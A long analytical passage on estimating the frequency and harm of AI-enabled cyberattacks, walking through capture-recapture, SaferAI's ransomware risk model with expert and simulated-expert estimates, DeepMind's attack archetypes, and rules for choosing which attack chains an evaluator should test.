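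So a threat model shouldn't include the figure "500 espionage attacks." The evaluator often only needs to find the detection rate at which the ranking changes. D ties with A and B when its total is 200, which happens at a detection rate of 10 / 200, or 5 percent. The evaluator can then ask specialists whether more or less than one espionage operation in twenty reaches the public record. They might agree that fewer do, even if their estimates range from 0.5 to 3 percent. If they can't agree, the evaluator should present both rankings. The totals only estimate frequency, so the evaluator still needs to estimate the harm from each chain before deciding what matters most.

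### When two lists can supply the rate

Capture-recapture is a way of estimating a detection rate without asking anyone to guess. Biologists use it to count fish by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching more. If half of the later catch has marks, they infer that they marked about half of the fish in the lake.

Two lists of attacks can do the same job. Suppose that banks report 100 cases of chain A, an email provider finds 40, and 20 cases appear on both lists. The banks' list contains half of the email provider's cases, so it probably contains about half of all cases, and the total is 200. In general:

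estimated total = (size of list 1 × size of list 2) / number on both lists

The two lists contain 120 separate cases between them, and 120 out of 200 gives the rate of 0.6 in the table.

This works if the population stays the same over the period, if the evaluator can match the records, and if being on one list doesn't make a case more or less likely to be on the other (the independence assumption). The last two conditions are reasonable to assume when two organisations find cases in unrelated ways, all cases are about equally easy to find, and the records share an identifier such as a payment number.

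Attack records often break the assumption that the two lists are independent. Both lists may favour large companies, which have the staff to notice an attack and the money to investigate. In the example, the 200 might include only attacks on large companies. Another thousand attacks on small companies could be missing from both lists, and the formula would still give 200. Lists also overlap too much when one publisher learns of a case from the other. Verizon's and Anthropic's studies are an extreme example, because both use the same set of banned accounts. Someone who treated them as independent lists would conclude that Anthropic had found nearly every attacker.

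Other kinds of dependence make the estimate too high. A victim usually hires only one firm of investigators, so a case on one firm's list is less likely to be on a competitor's. Anonymised records and different names for the same group also hide matches. Over five months in 2018, the two vendors that Bouwman and colleagues studied had 44 indicators in common, which made up 13 percent of one list and 1.3 percent of the other. The lists therefore held about 340 and 3,400 indicators, and the formula gives a total of about 26,000, seven times as many as the vendors had found between them. The vendors may have missed that many, or their lists may overlap so little just because they had different clients.

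With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but they still can't count attacks that no list could include. Capture-recapture is therefore most promising for common attacks like A, where the correction is small anyway. For D, where the evaluator most needs a good rate, there are few records, victims often don't know they were attacked, and governments keep many of the cases secret.

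### Attacks that have not happened yet

Dividing the number of recorded attacks by a detection rate can't account for attacks that nobody has tried, because zero divided by any rate is still zero. A more general objection to starting from records is that they show what people did with older models, while an evaluator wants to know what a new model will make possible.

Part of the problem is delay. When Anthropic's study of banned accounts came out in June 2026, its oldest records were more than a year old. Guru and colleagues are careful to say that their data show how attackers misuse generally available models today. They contrast those models with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that they describe as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws. They also call the data a guide to how attackers are likely to misuse future models. That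 seems plausible for existing habits but less so for abilities that no attacker has yet had.

The objection is stronger if some steps are rare in the records because models do them badly. Lateral movement, for instance, was rare among the banned accounts. Few attackers may have wanted help with it, or the models may not have been good enough at it to be worth asking. If the models were too weak, requests could rise quickly when a better one appears, and an evaluator who had dropped lateral movement because of its low count would miss the change.

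An evaluator can supplement the records with other kinds of evidence, as long as nobody mistakes it for a record of attacks. Experts can describe the attack chains they expect and say how likely each one is. Test results can show that a model now performs a step it used to fail. A red team can try a new chain against a realistic network and find out which parts don't work.

Expert judgment, test results and red-team exercises each have their own bias. Experts read the same published reports as everyone else, so they may reproduce the gaps in them. A test result shows that a model can do something, but not that any attacker will want to do it. Red teams are paid, have permission and don't risk prison if caught, so their incentives differ from those of real attackers. A new chain deserves more confidence when these sources agree than when only one supports it, although they will often share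 assumptions.

The label should be specific enough that someone can later say whether the forecast was right. For example, "By the end of 2027, investigators will confirm that a criminal gang used AI agents to rob at least 50 retailers in one campaign, with a probability of 20 percent" can be checked, while "AI agents will transform theft" is too vague. The entry should name the people who made the forecast, give its date and list the evidence they used. It should also stay out of the table of recorded frequencies, because that table covers only attacks that have already happened.

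Before calling an attack new, an evaluator should check the neglected records. Maschmeyer and colleagues point out that Russia's interference in the 2016 American election surprised most scholars and policymakers, who mainly expected large-scale espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure. The combination of stolen emails and online influence was unusual, but independent researchers had been documenting attacks on civil society for years.

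## Putting numbers on likelihood and harm

Even a perfectly corrected count treats a small invoice fraud and the shutdown of a hospital as one attack each. To compare them, analysts usually estimate how much harm each kind of attack does in an average year:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 20 gangs like the one that robbed the furniture retailer each try 50 retailers a year, succeed one time in ten and cost each victim $80,000. Together they make 1,000 attempts a year, of which 100 succeed, causing $8 million in harm.

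AI could raise any of the four factors. If it brings in five more gangs and lets each gang try 100 retailers instead of 50, the harm rises to $20 million, even though no single attempt is more likely to succeed or more damaging. An evaluator who tested only whether AI makes an attack more likely to succeed would miss the whole increase.

Few published models explain how AI's cyber capabilities might cause harm, according to GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. One detailed attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation SaferAI. It estimates all four factors for nine kinds of attack, first without AI and then with it.

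### How SaferAI chose nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues defined each scenario by its attacker, target and method. They graded attackers on a scale of operational capacity from OC1 (a hobbyist) to OC5 (a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states). They took the targets from official American and British lists of critical sectors. They based the methods on the DeepMind team's list of attack types, which they rewrote with cybersecurity experts because an entry such as "phishing" is only one step of an attack.

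They then kept combinations that were historically common, realistic and different from one another, and in which they expected AI to provide at least some uplift.

| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Small and medium companies | Invoice fraud by email |
| OC2 | Organisations with valuable data | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion |
| OC2 | Small and medium companies | Phishing for passwords to sell |
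| OC3 | Banks and other businesses | Flooding a service with traffic |
| OC3 | Small and medium companies | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Regional power company | Sabotage |
| OC4 | Major power company | Sabotage |
| OC5 | Defence contractor | Espionage with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

Two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in target size so that the team could look for signs that AI helps attackers take on larger and better-defended victims.

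### Where the baseline came from

In the baseline, attackers have no AI, or none that helps them. Murray and colleagues took most of their figures from the previous two or three years, before attackers used AI widely. Their sources were news reports, police and government agencies, and security companies. One expert reviewed each model.

The worked example is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. In it, a gang of about ten people breaks in through an unpatched flaw in an internet-facing program, copies the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

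Nobody publishes a count of such gangs, so the researchers narrowed down a larger group. They estimated that eight ransomware services had about 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that someone else supplies. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person gangs, and that 40 percent of those attack companies of the right size, which leaves 80. They assumed that 40 percent of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, which leaves 32, and that 29 percent of the 32 get in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten.

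The fractions are uncertain. For the second 40 percent, the sources included estimates from 30 to 96 percent for how often ransomware attacks involve data theft. Multiplying the fractions also assumes that gangs attacking smaller companies choose their methods much as other gangs do. The researchers gave a range of 1 to 40 gangs, which seems reasonable.

They estimated the number of attempts a year in three ways. A ten-person gang seemed to have enough staff for about 150. Past successes suggested 350, and the income needed to keep a gang together suggested 400. They settled on 200.

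The figure of 350 attempts came from dividing the number of successful attacks by an assumed success rate of about 10 percent. If the true rate were 5 percent, the same number of successes would imply 700 attempts, and the harm would stay the same. An evaluator who later corrects the success rate also has to reconsider the number of attempts.

### How the ATT&CK steps enter the formula

To estimate the probability of success, Murray and colleagues went through the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK and kept those whose failure would stop the attack. They left out Persistence because a fast gang can finish without arranging a way back in. They also left out Defense Evasion because an attacker who gets caught will already have failed at some other step. They gave Reconnaissance and Resource Development a success probability of 100 percent because a gang that fails at these never makes an attempt.

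The other nine tactics had these baseline probabilities:

| Tactic | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Initial Access | 60% |
| Execution | 50% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% |
| Discovery | 85% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% |
| Collection | 90% |
| Command and Control | 90% |
| Exfiltration | 85% |
| Impact | 80% |

Each figure is the chance that the step works if the previous one did, so the researchers could multiply them:

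0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.064

Every step succeeds at least half the time, but the gang completes only about one attack in 16 because the success rates multiply. Small improvements multiply too, so if AI made each of the nine steps 6 percent more likely to work, the whole attack would become about 69 percent more likely to work. Perfecting one step helps much more if that step often fails. Perfect Execution would double the overall success rate, while perfect Collection would raise it by only 11 percent.

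The model's main simplification is that each step either works or fails. A gang that steals the data but can't encrypt the files therefore counts as having failed, although the victim may still face large costs.

For damage, the researchers assumed that 30 percent of victims pay an average ransom of $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery adds $650,000. Rounding the total to $0.8 million gives the baseline:

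10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The researchers checked their ransom estimate against outside data. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as these gangs, total payments would be about $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This is somewhat reassuring, but recovery costs make up four-fifths of the harm in this scenario, and the researchers reported no similar check on those.

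### From benchmark scores to uplift

Murray and colleagues wanted to tie the effect of AI to something measurable, so they looked at about two dozen cyber benchmarks. They rejected all but two, often because the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to mark the answers. The first of the two, Cybench, has 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The second, BountyBench, uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Its tasks did not come ranked by difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank them and a human expert check part of the ranking.

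They then asked experts to imagine an AI system that can do a particular task and every easier one, and to estimate a factor for gangs using that system. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an earlier pilot that did this for a single step.

Each factor was estimated from one benchmark. BountyBench informed the estimates for Initial Access, Execution, Privilege Escalation, the number of gangs and the number of attempts. Cybench informed those for Lateral Movement, Impact, damage and the chance that a victim pays. The researchers acknowledged that neither benchmark suits ransom negotiation. They chose Cybench because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of the quality of the encryption, which might affect the victim's decision. However, skill at these puzzles is very weak evidence of skill at pressuring a victim to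 pay.

Converting a real score into a level of difficulty was also awkward. The best system the researchers knew of on BountyBench had solved five of the 47 tasks, which they had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to do the 14 easiest tasks. This rule gives credit for the hard tasks, but the system had solved only two of those 14.

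### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The researchers collected the estimates for the ransomware scenario through a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values, making 50 sets of numbers per expert in each round. Between the rounds, people with strong forecasting records led an online workshop.

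Much of the discussion was about criminals' incentives. Some experts thought that technical skill wasn't the main obstacle to starting a ransomware gang. A newcomer has to be accepted by a ransomware service (LockBit asked for a deposit of one bitcoin), and victims have to recognise the name and take the threat seriously. Others thought newcomers could manage alone with old ransomware code, especially where law enforcement is weak. The experts agreed that AI could save a lot of time finding flaws and writing exploits, but some doubted that a gang would use that time to attack more often if doing so made arrest more likely. Benchmark scores can't show whether skill is the main obstacle for newcomers or whether gangs would use the time saved to attack more often.

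Estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs and the damage, varied much more than estimates of probabilities, and the spread grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Probability estimates may have varied less partly because they can't exceed 100 percent. One expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it.

Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much expert time, so the researchers instead had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five characters, including a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

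Both human and simulated experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70 percent lower. The humans' estimates of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they were accurate, because one model produced all five opinions.

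The team combined the estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, calculates the total harm, and repeats this 100,000 times. Drawing every factor from the same expert keeps related opinions together. For example, an expert who expects AI to create many new gangs may also expect each gang to attack more often. The result is a range of possible totals.

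### What the models estimated

The table gives the most likely values for ransomware against small and medium companies. The AI columns come from the simulated experts. The team didn't ask for new estimates of the four steps that already had a baseline of at least 85 percent, so the table leaves them out.

| Factor | No useful AI | Best AI scores used in October 2025 | AI that can do all the benchmark tasks |
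|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Initial Access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

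Simply multiplying the factors in each column, as for the baseline, gives about $104 million, $245 million and $555 million a year. The first figure differs from $102 million only because of rounding. No single factor changes dramatically between the first two columns, but together the changes more than double the harm.

This is only a rough comparison, because the most likely values of several factors don't multiply to the most likely total. The simulation's most likely total for the October 2025 level was $103 million, against a baseline of $102 million. Comparing those two figures would wrongly suggest that AI had no effect, because the baseline is a simple product, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The simulation's 5th and 95th percentiles were about $9 million and $1.7 billion. Murray and colleagues therefore measure uplift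 by comparing averages.

By that measure, AI at the October 2025 level increased harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in email invoice fraud by hobbyists. AI that could do every benchmark task increased it further. The increases followed no clear pattern by attackers' skill. None of the four factors dominated across the scenarios, though the number of attempts was never the largest contributor. Among the ATT&CK tactics, Execution, Impact and Initial Access gained the most overall, but the results varied widely between scenarios. There was no clear sign in the ransomware models that gangs would shift to larger companies.

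The two exceptions were ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states, where the estimated harm fell. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might slow down or mislead attackers who were already highly skilled. But part of the fall probably came from the way the researchers turned ranges into averages. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used this formula:

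average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline for some quantity runs from 5 to 100, with 10 most likely, which gives an average of about 24. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 12 but narrows the range to 5 to 20, the average falls to about 12. The estimate halves even though the higher most likely value implies that AI helps the attacker. Murray and colleagues noticed that their simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow.

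"Seven of nine" also isn't the share of attacks that AI makes worse, because the researchers had left out scenarios where they expected negligible uplift.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the results can still help set priorities, but even a ranking of the nine scenarios seems doubtful because eight rely on simulated experts. The models also assume that every attacker has full access to the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve. Those assumptions raise the estimates, while the simulated experts' caution lowers them.

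The capability level labelled current is out of date too. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the tasks in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 percent in early 2025. Later that year, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55 percent of the tasks its developer tested. The best BountyBench score in the study was 12.5 percent, and the BountyBench leaderboard didn't yet include newer models. Going by Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, today's best models are probably closer to the last column of the table than to the middle one, at least for finding and exploiting flaws. An evaluator can enter a new score without questioning the experts again, but once a model solves every task, the benchmark can't measure further progress.

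### Why loss data are hard to use

The formula also needs a figure for damage, and a few very large losses can determine the average. Suppose 99 retailers lose $100,000 each and one loses $90 million. The average loss is about $1 million, ten times what a typical victim lost. An evaluator who sampled 20 of these cases at random would have an 80 percent chance of missing the largest one, and would then estimate the average at $100,000.

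Real data are skewed in the same way. In one survey that Murray and colleagues used, the average ransom demand to companies with revenue of $10 million to $50 million was $1.7 million, but the median was $330,000. A later edition gave an "average" payment of $106,000. For their baseline, the researchers treated this as a median and multiplied it by the earlier ratio of about five to get a mean of $550,000. If $106,000 was already the mean, the expected ransom per successful attack falls from $165,000 to about $32,000, but total damage falls by only 16 percent because most of it is recovery cost.

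Experts can't easily correct for rare disasters by intuition, and Murray and colleagues suggest modelling them separately. GovAI does something like this by focusing on one severe case, in which AI helps attackers develop data-destroying worms (self-spreading programs) similar to WannaCry and NotPetya. However, Woods and Böhme (2021) reviewed empirical studies of cyber harm in *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk* and found that neither typical nor extreme losses were exceptional, so modellers shouldn't assume that cyber losses follow different patterns from other losses.

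Companies also report losses unreliably. Some keep quiet to protect their reputation, and others never discover the attack. Those that answer a survey may be answering a different question from the evaluator's. The survey behind the ransom figures asked about each company's most significant attack, which probably pushed the answers up. It found that 56 percent of victims paid and got their data back, while other sources put the share who paid at about 30 percent. Verizon's data support the lower figure. For companies with revenue below $10 million, the survey's average recovery cost rose from $160,000 to $1.2 million in a single year. This seems more likely to reflect a change in who answered, or a few huge losses, than a real sevenfold increase.

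Insurers have better reasons to record costs accurately, but their records cover only their own customers. They leave out small businesses without a policy and companies that insurers rejected for poor security. A loss below the deductible may never become a claim, and a payout can't show the full size of a loss above the policy's limit.

Even accurate loss data can mislead readers about what caused the losses. Woods and Böhme show that simple comparisons can make security spending appear to increase the rate of compromise. This could happen if companies that attract more attackers also buy more protection. Similarly, AI could appear to increase losses more than it does if the most ambitious gangs adopt it first.

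To get better data, organisations would have to share what they now keep private. *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, describes cryptographic methods that can calculate totals for a group of companies without revealing any one company's incidents or losses. These methods would make sharing easier, but they can't count losses that nobody noticed.

Some harm doesn't translate well into money. Murray and colleagues measured everything in dollars to keep their scenarios comparable, but they recognised that attacks can also cause psychological harm or deaths. The cost of a stolen aircraft design is especially hard to estimate, because the owner still has the design.

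### Total harm and the harm AI adds

The invented example from the previous section can include harm. The number of attacks comes from the estimated detection rates. The example counts every attack as a success, so this number already combines the first three factors of the formula. The harm per attack and the effect of AI are also invented.

| Chain | Attacks | Harm per attack | Total harm | Increase from AI | Added harm |
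|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Payment fraud by phishing | 200 | $0.05m | $10m | 50% | $5m |
| B. Mass exploitation for credentials | 200 | $0.2m | $40m | 200% | $80m |
| C. Ransomware | 100 | $2m | $200m | 20% | $40m |
| D. Long-term espionage | 500 | $1m | $500m | 10% | $50m |
| D, at the higher detection rate | 100 | $1m | $100m | 10% | $10m |

Chain A has the most records, and chain D does the most total harm, or chain C does if D's detection rate is higher. But chain B adds the most harm under either estimate of D's detection rate.

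A government deciding how to protect its companies should look at total harm, and so should care a great deal about C and D, which do enormous damage with or without AI. An evaluator deciding whether a new model makes the world more dangerous needs the added harm instead. Choosing tests by total harm would favour attacks that are already serious, even if AI barely changes them. Percentage increase alone is also a poor basis for choosing tests, because tripling a trivial harm still leaves it small.

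To calculate added harm, the evaluator needs a baseline without AI. If B's $40 million came from recent records, it might already include attacks that AI made possible, and adding a 200 percent increase would count some of AI's effect twice. Murray and colleagues reduced this problem by using older data, but older data may miss other changes in crime. A percentage increase also can't be applied to an attack that nobody has yet carried out, so the evaluator has to estimate the number of attackers and attempts with AI directly.

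The percentages for AI are the least certain numbers in the table, so the evaluator should check how much they would have to change to alter the ranking. With 500 espionage attacks, D overtakes B if AI raises D's harm by more than 16 percent instead of 10. No published method can reliably distinguish 10 percent from 16, and SaferAI's espionage model gave a negative number. With 100 espionage attacks, AI would have to raise D's harm by more than 80 percent for D to overtake B. B's lead therefore depends on both how many espionage operations go unrecorded and how much AI increases their harm.

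*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) recommends that threat-intelligence teams and AI companies build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. If the database tracked the outcomes of attacks and included similar attackers who didn't use AI, evaluators could estimate some of these percentages from evidence and rely less on expert guesses.

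## Choosing which chains to test

An evaluator can usually build realistic tests for only a few attack chains. Harm estimates help narrow the list, but the evaluator still has to decide whether to test a common fraud, a rare disaster or an attack that AI makes much easier.

### DeepMind's three criteria

Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind chose their archetypes by three criteria.

- *Prevalence.* Attackers often use this kind of attack in real incidents.
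- *Severity.* A successful attack does serious damage, which the paper's first version divides into financial loss, disrupted operations, harm to reputation and exposure of sensitive data.
- *Likelihood to benefit from AI.* AI could give attackers much more skill or speed, especially at steps that have depended on ingenuity, specialist knowledge or slow manual work.

The team says it applied the criteria "in conjunction", but it doesn't publish a score for each archetype or explain how it would rank a common, mild attack against a rare, severe one. Zero-day attacks were presumably included for their severity, since the team describes them as the most sophisticated type and links them to advanced attackers. The team concedes that denial-of-service attacks often matter less for data breaches, but they can shut down a service. Each choice is defensible, but an outsider couldn't reproduce the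 list from the criteria.

The third criterion can hide mistakes, because a team that picks only the attacks where it expects AI to help won't find out if AI also helps with one it left out. The DeepMind team based its expectations partly on existing capability evaluations, which it criticises elsewhere for overlooking evasion and persistence. To catch such mistakes, a team could also test a common, harmful attack in which experts expect AI to help very little, and conclude that the experts were wrong if a model does well on it.

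The first version of the paper also describes an analysis of impact and likelihood, which estimated likelihood from how known, mostly state-linked groups used Gemini. This data leaves out most criminal gangs, everyone who used another company's model, and any state group that Google hadn't identified. For example, the theft by the gang that robbed the furniture retailer wouldn't have affected the estimated likelihood of similar thefts. Spies also have more reason than such a gang to ask for help staying hidden.

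Likelihoods based on AI use also miss attacks that work well without AI. A gang that can buy a working password cheaply has little reason to ask a model for help getting in, however often it attacks.

### The seven archetypes

| Archetype | What the attacker does | Examples from 2024 | Earlier examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Tricks a person with a false message | LoanDepot ransomware attack; Pepco social engineering attack | Democratic National Committee email leak (2016) |
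| Malware | Runs a harmful program on the victim's computers | Black Basta | WannaCry (2017); NotPetya (2017) |
| Denial of service | Overwhelms a service so that nobody can use it | Very large attacks on Cloudflare | Dyn (2016); GitHub (2018) |
| Man-in-the-middle | Intercepts messages between two parties, and may change them | GuptiMiner, by the Kimsuky group | Superfish adware (2015); KRACK Wi-Fi vulnerability (2017) |
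| SQL injection | Slips database commands into a website's input | GambleForce | Heartland Payment Systems (2008); TalkTalk (2015) |
| Zero-day attack | Exploits a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about | Fortinet FortiGate | Stuxnet (2010); Sony Pictures (2014) |
| Cross-site scripting | Plants code in a web page that runs in visitors' browsers | Two incidents | None |

The first version of the paper refers to seven archetypes but lists only six. The current version adds the seventh, cross-site scripting, but its appendix on bottlenecks still covers only the original six, so an evaluator who wanted to test cross-site scripting would have to identify its bottlenecks independently.

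Rodriguez and colleagues don't report that the attackers used AI in any of the 20 examples. Eleven date from 2008 to 2018, before attackers had anything like today's language models. Two of those eleven aren't really attack chains, since Superfish was advertising software and KRACK was a flaw in Wi-Fi.

The AI records seem to have had little influence on the list of archetypes, since much the same list could have been drawn from a security textbook. The paper publishes 30 examples of attempted AI misuse from Google's 12,000 instances, and several clearly involve phishing or malware. None mentions denial of service, man-in-the-middle attacks, SQL injection, cross-site scripting or zero-days, though two describe research on flaws that were already public. Thirty examples can't represent 12,000, so the other archetypes may well appear in the unpublished records.

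The records probably had more influence on the weights. The benchmark weights each technique by how common it is in real attacks, and the first version suggests that the overall score could also weight attack chains by how common or critical they are. An evaluator could therefore update the weights as attackers' habits change, without changing the list of archetypes.

The list also has no archetype for exploiting a known flaw that the victim hasn't patched, although SQL injection and cross-site scripting cover some cases, and WannaCry, listed under malware, spread through an unpatched flaw. In Verizon's data, 31 percent of breaches began with the exploitation of a software flaw. SaferAI's ransomware model also starts with an unpatched flaw, and attackers in the published misuse examples ask about known flaws. Exploiting known, unpatched flaws therefore seems the most obvious candidate for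 an eighth archetype.

### One attack under several headings

The seven archetypes are different kinds of things. Phishing is a way of reaching a victim, and malware is a tool. SQL injection and cross-site scripting exploit particular types of flaw. "Zero-day" describes who knows about a flaw, so an SQL injection attack can also be a zero-day attack. Denial of service describes the result of an attack, and man-in-the-middle describes the attacker's position.

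A single attack can therefore belong under several headings. The theft at the furniture retailer was phishing because it began with a false invoice, and malware because the invoice installed a program. If the program had used an unknown flaw, the theft would also have been a zero-day attack. The categories overlap in DeepMind's own table too, which lists the LoanDepot ransomware attack under phishing, although ransomware is malware, and Stuxnet under zero-day attacks, although Stuxnet was a worm.

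The overlap matters when an evaluator combines the results into one score. Suppose a new model is much better at writing malicious attachments and no better at anything else. DeepMind's appendix lists creating the malicious payload as a bottleneck for phishing, and developing new malware as a bottleneck for malware. The one improvement could therefore raise the scores for two of the seven archetypes and be counted twice in the combined score.

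The headings also omit the attacker's goal. Phishing can end in a stolen payment, a leaked archive or a hospital without working computers, and the steps after the first email differ in each case. This is partly why Murray and colleagues had to rewrite the list for SaferAI's risk models.

In its survey of experts, the DeepMind team sorted 13 historical cases into more natural groups: attacks on critical infrastructure, destructive and ransomware attacks, espionage by states, and major data breaches. These groups also overlap a little, since a ransomware gang may steal data too, but a test designer can use them to see how the attack should end. The team chose the 13 cases for their exceptionally high impact, a different criterion from the one used for the archetypes. Only Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya appear in both lists.

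### What broad archetypes are good for

Broad archetypes stay relevant for years. Each of the first six has an example from 2024 and another from 2017 or earlier, so evaluators could plausibly use the same set to compare models released several years apart. A chain copied from the six-hour credential theft would become outdated much sooner, because that attack depended on a particular kind of AI coding tool and on playbooks that the attacker could replace at any time.

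They are also easy to explain. A hospital director who hears that a model makes phishing cheaper has some idea of what to worry about, while "AI-managed scanning through hijacked cloud infrastructure" would need a long explanation. They also don't require secret data, so a university team with no access to Mandiant's case files can still build a phishing test and compare its results with someone else's.

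The age of the examples is also an advantage. An attack from 2015 gives a cleaner baseline than one from 2026 because it is good evidence of what attackers could do before they had AI. Old incidents are poor evidence, though, of what attackers now want from AI.

A broad archetype leaves the test designer too much freedom. One team might test phishing with a single email to a clerk, while another uses a month-long correspondence with a diplomat. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, yet both teams would report a result for "phishing".

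An evaluator can get most of the benefits of both approaches by keeping the broad name but defining it with one specific chain. "Phishing" might stand for "a small gang emails false invoices to regional retailers and keeps the payments", with links to the incidents behind each step. When that chain goes out of date, the evaluator replaces it, notes the date and runs both versions once on the same model to measure how much the change affects the score. Price statisticians do something similar when a shop stops selling a product they track.

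### Five ways to fill two places

The invented chains from earlier sections show how much the selection rule matters. A is payment fraud by phishing, B is mass exploitation for credentials, C is ransomware and D is long-term espionage. Suppose the evaluator has the budget to test only two. The table shows which two chains would be chosen under each of five rules, first with 500 espionage attacks and then with 100.

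| Rule | With 500 espionage attacks | With 100 espionage attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | D, with A or B (tied) | A and B |
| Most total harm | C and D | C and D |
| Most AI-added harm | B and D | B and C |
| Worst plausible case | C and D | C and D |
| Coverage of attackers and targets | A and D | A and D |

*Most frequent* is the easiest rule to apply, especially with the raw records, which give A and B without any estimation. It suits a company that wants to train its staff against the attacks they will probably face. But it can lead an evaluator to test A, which does only $10 million of harm in total, and leave out ransomware, which does $200 million.

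Under *most total harm*, the evaluator tests C and D whichever espionage figure is right. That stability is an advantage, but AI makes the smallest percentage difference in these two chains. A model could triple the harm from B without the evaluator noticing, because neither test would cover the work B requires.

*Most AI-added harm* corrects this by giving B a place under either figure. The second place depends on the number of espionage attacks. With 500, AI adds $50 million to D's harm and $40 million to C's, so D gets the place. With 100, the amount AI adds to D's harm falls to $10 million, so C gets it instead.

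*Worst plausible case* selects chains by how bad a single attack could get, rather than by average harm. Ransomware might spread by itself through hundreds of hospitals, or a spy inside a power company might one day switch the power off. This rule picks the same pair here as the total-harm rule, but the tests would differ. The test for D would represent an ordinary theft of secrets under the total-harm rule, but would end in sabotage under this one. The choice also depends on which scenarios the evaluator thinks of. If one of the passwords stolen in B gave access to the systems of a software company with thousands of customers, B could be as bad as C or D.

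*Coverage* means choosing the most varied set possible. A and D are the furthest apart, since A is a cheap theft from a small company and D is a patient operation by a state. The rule is useful when the harm estimates are too poor to trust, and Murray and colleagues partly followed it when they chose scenarios with attackers ranging from hobbyists to top-priority state operations. It works quite well when there are nine places to fill, but with only two it leaves out B, where AI adds the most harm.

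DeepMind's three criteria could become a sixth rule, but the result depends on how the evaluator combines them. Multiplying the number of attacks by the harm per attack and AI's percentage increase gives the AI-added harm, so this method picks the same pairs as the AI-added harm rule. The evaluator could instead rank the chains on each criterion and add the ranks. With 500 espionage attacks, this also picks B and D. With 100, B comes first and A ties with C for second, even though AI adds eight times as much harm to C, because ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps between chains.

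Using the five rules and two espionage figures, an evaluator can justify every possible pair except A with C, or five of the six. An evaluator who looks at the chains before choosing a rule could defend almost any selection, including the one that is cheapest to build or makes the model look best. The evaluator should write down the rule, and how to settle ties, before estimating the harm from each chain.

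For a developer deciding whether a new model is dangerous, B is the strongest choice because it has the most added harm under both espionage figures. The choice between C and D for the second slot is closer. C has better evidence, but D involves a different kind of attacker and includes some of the worst plausible outcomes. I lean towards D because its 10 percent increase from AI is so uncertain, and a good test is one of the few ways to find out whether that figure is far too low.

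### How OpenAI states its priorities

AI developers tend to start from the worst plausible case. According to guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, threat modelling typically begins with the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure or major economic damage from data breaches. The modeller then states what tools, skills and resources the attack requires, and considers attackers ranging from novices to well-resourced groups. British bank regulators instead start with scenarios that intelligence suggests are probable.

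OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe only if an event kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the invented example, chains A to D together cause $750 million of harm a year, so none would come close to qualifying on its average figures.

OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, a way to measure the capability, and a threat model in which the harm is severe. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. The outcome must be "net new", meaning that the tools available in about 2021 could not have produced it at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker.

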